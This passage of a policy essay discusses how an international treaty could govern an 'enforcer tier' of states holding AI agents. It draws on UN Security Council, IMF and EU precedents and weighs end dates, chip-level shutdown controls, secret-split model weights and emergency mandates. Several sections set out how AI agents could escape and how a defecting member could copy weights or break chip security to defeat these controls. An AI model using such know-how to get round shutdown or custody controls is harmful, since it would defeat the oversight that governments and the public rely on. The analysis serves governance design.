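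Two permanent seats have also changed hands without an amendment. In 1971 the General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing, instead of the one in Taiwan, as China's representative. In December 1991 Boris Yeltsin wrote to the secretary-general that Russia would continue the Soviet Union's membership, including its Council seat. VOA's *Україна знову закликає позбавити Росію права вето в Радбезі ООН* reports that Volodymyr Yelchenko, a former Ukrainian diplomat, complained that the General Assembly never voted on this. At a conference in New York in December 2026, lawyers discussed a proposal that Ukraine, another successor to the Soviet Union, should claim the seat.

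An AI treaty that named its members could face the same dispute if a member broke up or had two rival governments. The treaty would need rules for who inherited the seat and who controlled the agents until that was settled.

### Security Council reform in 2026

Governments have formally negotiated over the UN Security Council's membership since 2009. In July 2026 the General Assembly passed the talks on to its next session, a step that IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026) calls an "annual ritual". India's ambassador said that 17 rounds had produced no concrete outcome (Pandey, *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations*, 2026).

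The negotiators do not yet have a common text to amend. China opposes starting work on one before there is a clear consensus, and it opposes deadlines and settling the issues one at a time, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke favourably of rotating regional seats, which would bring in more developing countries without creating new permanent members. India wants a permanent seat with a veto. Outlook India's *UNSC Permanent Members Without Veto Would Be 'Second-Class'* quotes its ambassador as arguing that new long-term members without a veto would not change how the five permanent members make decisions. The voting-power figures from 1965 support his argument.

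Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in September that negotiators had put forward different options for the first time. She also said that expecting the five permanent members to agree to reform was "not really realistic", according to Louis (2026), in *UNGA President sees some progress towards UNSC reform*. Another route to reform is the review conference that the General Assembly agreed in 1955 to hold at some point. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, urges diplomats to start preparing for a review.

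In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders declared their commitment to UN reform, according to Report's *China, Russia and US call for UN reform in joint declaration* (2026). They did not say that this would include changing the Security Council or the veto. The Infobae opinion article *La cumbre entre Trump, Xi y Putin y la reforma* (2026) warns that the result could be an administrative reorganisation that leaves the veto intact. By its count, the five permanent members had cast about 332 vetoes by then, nearly half of them Soviet or Russian.

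The five permanent seats on the UN Security Council have thus lasted more than eighty years, although many governments think the list is wrong. Guterres said in December that he did not consider Europe important enough to justify three of the five, according to Sega's *Шефът на ООН поиска реферма в Съвета за сигурност* (2026).

### Five rules for changing members

Founders who wanted to avoid this outcome could borrow from institutions that have tried to make change routine.

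The International Monetary Fund reviews its members' quotas, which largely determine their votes, at least every five years. Changing quotas takes 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, can block any change. A 1978 amendment raised the majority for several other major decisions from 80 to 85 per cent, which helped the United States keep its veto as its share shrank.

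In 2010 IMF members agreed to move more than 6 per cent of quotas to fast-growing economies, but the US Congress's delay in approving the change held it up until January 2016. The review that ended in 2023 raised every quota by the same proportion, so shares did not change. The IMF was still exploring a new formula in October 2026. The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026) reports that it could raise Ethiopia's share, and that the G-24, a group of developing countries, wants protection for small members. At the World Bank, China holds about 6 per cent of shares, less than half of what the economic formula suggests, according to The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply*. American and other Western officials have resisted a larger Chinese vote, saying that there is no consensus and that China lacks transparency.

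A review date puts the subject on the agenda. To shift power as well, the review needs a formula that applies automatically unless a large majority rejects it, and no single member should be able to block the result.

A country that wants to join the European Union must meet criteria that the EU published in 1993, including stable democracy and a working market economy. Every member must also agree to each step, so any of them can add a condition after a candidate has met the published ones. North Macedonia became a candidate in 2005, but Greece held it up for years over the country's name. After North Macedonia changed its name in 2019, France blocked the opening of talks, and Bulgaria did so a year later over history and language.

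In 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that UN members could not make their votes on a new applicant depend on conditions that are not in the Charter, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept blocking each other's candidates until a 1955 deal admitted sixteen countries at once. If an enforcer tier admits new members by published conditions, it therefore needs an independent body to decide whether an applicant has met them, and a rule that a qualified applicant is admitted unless most members object.

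Admitting new members would also make it more likely that an agent escapes. If each member independently had a 1 per cent chance each year of letting an agent escape, the yearly chance of at least one escape would be 2 per cent with two members and nearly 10 per cent with ten. Founders could reduce this risk by giving new members votes and inspectors but not agents.

Suspending a member for breaking the rules fails if the accused or a single ally can block it. In 1974 most of the Security Council wanted to expel South Africa from the UN over apartheid, but the United States, Britain and France vetoed it. The General Assembly instead rejected the South African delegation's credentials, which kept it out of the Assembly's work until 1994. EU governments can suspend a member's voting rights for seriously violating the Union's values, but all the others must first agree that the violation occurred.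 Poland and Hungary each promised to protect the other from suspension.

In April 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote, after independent investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. Syria's allies could not block the decision. But the suspension did not make Syria give a full account of its weapons, because Syria had little use for its right to vote. To change a member's behavior, suspension has to take away something the member needs.

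**Fixed terms.** The ten elected members of the Security Council leave after two years and cannot stand again immediately. This works because they give up only a seat. A state leaving an enforcer tier would have to give up its agents, and others would need to be able to verify that it had. When South Africa abandoned its nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors could compare its stock of enriched uranium with its production records. AI weights are much harder to account for. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that nobody has worked out how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, notes that ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips.

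Time limits on membership would be easier to enforce if no member held agents by itself. NATO jointly owns a fleet of radar aircraft, registers the planes in Luxembourg and flies them with multinational crews. When Germany withdrew its crew members from the Libyan operation in 2011, the aircraft kept flying without them. A state whose term in the tier had ended could likewise take its staff home and leave the agents behind.

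The MIRI draft sets a term for the head of its technical body, where one is easy to enforce, but not for the United States and China as members of the Executive Council. The head would serve four years, renewable once, and the Council could dismiss that person sooner.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and its limits ended with it. A ban on agents would also end if it had the same end date as the enforcers.

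The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran handled expiry more cleverly. The Security Council lifted its sanctions, but if any of the main parties complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote and so let the sanctions return, but it could not use its veto to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China called the procedure invalid. The same device would suit an enforcer tier, because if the members' powers ended unless a vote renewed them, a veto would end those powers rather than preserve them.

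### Why a tier with agents might be permanent

All five rules assume that a member will obey a decision that goes against it. States usually obey such decisions because they would lose allies, trade or security if they refused, but a member with exclusive agents might not need any of these.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, explains how power gained in this way could last. Rulers normally depend on soldiers and officials whose loyalty may waver. If AI systems replaced those people, a regime could try to make the systems permanently loyal. Advanced AI might also allow governments to make commitments that stayed binding even after everyone involved regretted them. A country or coalition much stronger than the rest of the world combined would have no competitor to replace it. It could become a world government in practice, with a constitution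 that might last for an extremely long time.

A promise to step down later would then lose its force as the members grew stronger. Suppose that staying is worth *V* to a member and that the other states could impose a loss of *P* if it refused to leave. It goes peacefully only while *P* is greater than *V*. If *V* starts at 10 and grows by 20 per cent a year, while *P* starts at 40 and shrinks by 10 per cent a year, the promise holds for *t* years as long as

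40 × 0.9ᵗ > 10 × 1.2ᵗ,

which is true for about 4.8 years. If *V* doubled and *P* halved every year, it would hold for only one. The figures are invented, but the direction is the worrying part. A handover that everyone believed in at the signing could become unenforceable before its date.

The argument depends on several uncertain premises. Drexler thinks defensive services could stop agents from giving anyone such an advantage. Developers cannot yet reliably make AI systems loyal to anybody, so permanent loyalty may be impossible. Members with similar agents could restrain one another, although they could also agree to share the privilege. A tier that obeyed its own ban, as in the MIRI draft, would control inspectors and chips, which successors could take over much more easily than they could take over agents.

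Governments may not notice when it becomes impossible to remove a member. Barnett argues, about restraining AI development in general, that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance and that governments should therefore act early. For an enforcer tier, that means putting a removal mechanism in place before the members receive their agents.

### An end date, shutdown controls and split weights

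MacAskill's proposed project to build AGI includes three protections, and he says two of them are in case the United States defects. The founders' votes would not be enough protection, since half of the project's computing would be done there.

The draft treaty published by Forethought would be interim. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee could decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. The interim design follows Intelsat, whose 1964 interim agreement aimed for permanent arrangements by January 1970 but stayed in force until they took effect in February 1973. The United States did give up control, and the other members lost only money and influence because of the delay.

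MacAskill's treaty has no rule for what happens if the members cannot agree on new terms. The United States could block them with its 52 per cent of the votes, and the old terms would presumably continue. The five years would also begin when the leading member's advantage was about to grow fastest. An earlier end date would help, as would a default that suited the other members, such as moving to equal votes if talks failed. Even then, an end date only removes a defector's legal claim to stay, and other states would still have to make it leave.

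Shutdown controls could give members a way to act against a host government that defects. Leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that could turn off the project's data centres. A switch that waits for an order to stop would be easy to defeat, because the host could cut the cable or replace the hardware. It would be safer if the chips worked only while they kept receiving fresh permission, since cutting the connection would then stop them. To keep them running, the host would have to break the chips' own security.

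Somebody would also have to decide how many members it takes to press the switch. If any one of nine could do so, and each had a 2 per cent chance a year of doing it wrongly, the system would be shut down wrongly in about one year in six. If it took two, the chance would fall to about 1.3 per cent a year, but a defector would be safe if only one of its eight partners was willing to act.

Controls built into chips can also hurt the members that obey them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement between two rival blocs that both fear a catastrophe if they race. If either side can abandon the agreement quickly, cheating gains little because the other side can soon respond. But if the chips enforce fixed rules, a side that has secretly learned to get around them gains a head start while the honest side is still trying to unlock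 its chips.

MacAskill's remaining protection is to encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, if technically feasible, so that decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. Mathematicians have known since 1979 how to split a secret key so that, for example, any six of nine holders can rebuild it and any five learn nothing. With nine founders, this would be a real check on the strongest member, the United States, which would need five others to unlock the model, while any six others could unlock it without the United States.

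The check protects a stored model much better than a running one, because chips have to work with the weights while they run the model. Barnett thinks a developer could extract weights from its own secure hardware more easily than an outsider could. The weights of the largest open models total about a terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to copy over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a thief could run it on a small cluster.

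Keeping the weights in the building where developers trained them would make them harder to copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this might be feasible in one to five years. But the security would have to stop insiders from the host country, so other countries would have to help run it.

| Protection | If a member refuses to leave | If it seizes the data centres on its soil | If it has already copied the weights |
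|---|---|---|---|
| End date | Removes its legal claim | No protection | No protection |
| Shutdown controls | Others can stop the shared systems | Works if the chips need fresh permission that it cannot forge | Stops the shared systems, but not the copy |
| Split weights | Others can refuse to unlock the model | Protects stored weights, but probably not running ones | No protection |

The last column matters most because a government planning to defect would copy the weights first. The founders could make copying harder by placing the most capable agents outside the strongest member's territory, with staff from several countries. But MacAskill puts half of the data centres in the United States partly because he thinks the country would not join otherwise. The strongest member might therefore refuse the safest arrangement.

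Outsiders would then depend on leverage that a defector could not copy, such as control of the machines that make new chips. Without new chips, the defector could still run the stolen agents but would find it harder to expand. This leverage would fade if the agents helped the defector build its own supply chain.

### A provisional tier in an emergency

If a dangerous agent were already spreading, governments would not have time to negotiate membership rules. The few states able to stop it would act, and most people would want them to. It is harder to say how long that would entitle them to stay in charge.

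In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission set out narrow conditions under which a state may plead necessity for breaking an obligation. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, it must not seriously damage other states' essential interests, and the state must not have contributed to the danger. The United States or China would have difficulty meeting the last condition if one of its own companies had built the agent. The plea never excuses aggression, and it lasts only as long as the danger, so it could cover disabling a data centre during an emergency but not keeping a monopoly on agents afterwards.

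A provisional tier would therefore need a short mandate from other states soon after it began to act, and that mandate would lapse unless they renewed it. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless parliament extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority and later ones need 60 per cent. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter version in "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), in which the required majority rises to 60, 70 and finally 80 per cent. If renewing the tier's mandate took 80 per cent of the General Assembly, any 39 countries could end it by voting against renewal.

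That rule could end the mandate while the danger was still real, perhaps because 39 governments were angry about something else. As with any renewal date, the ban itself should outlast the mandate, and the treaty should name a successor in advance, such as an inspectorate without agents of its own. An independent panel should declare the emergency, because enforcers who could declare one themselves could use a modest incident as a reason to take power.

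The members should not come out of the emergency much stronger than they went in, or they might ignore the vote that ended it. They could use the agents they already had, but should need outside approval to train better ones. That rule might be too strict if the hostile agent was improving, in which case approval would have to come within hours. Other countries should hold shutdown controls from the first day. Serving in the provisional tier should not entitle a member to a permanent seat.

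The UN Charter shows why a temporary arrangement needs a firm end. Article 106 let the five permanent members of the Security Council act together to keep the peace until UN members had agreed to supply the Council with armed forces. Members never made those agreements, and Article 106 is still in the Charter.
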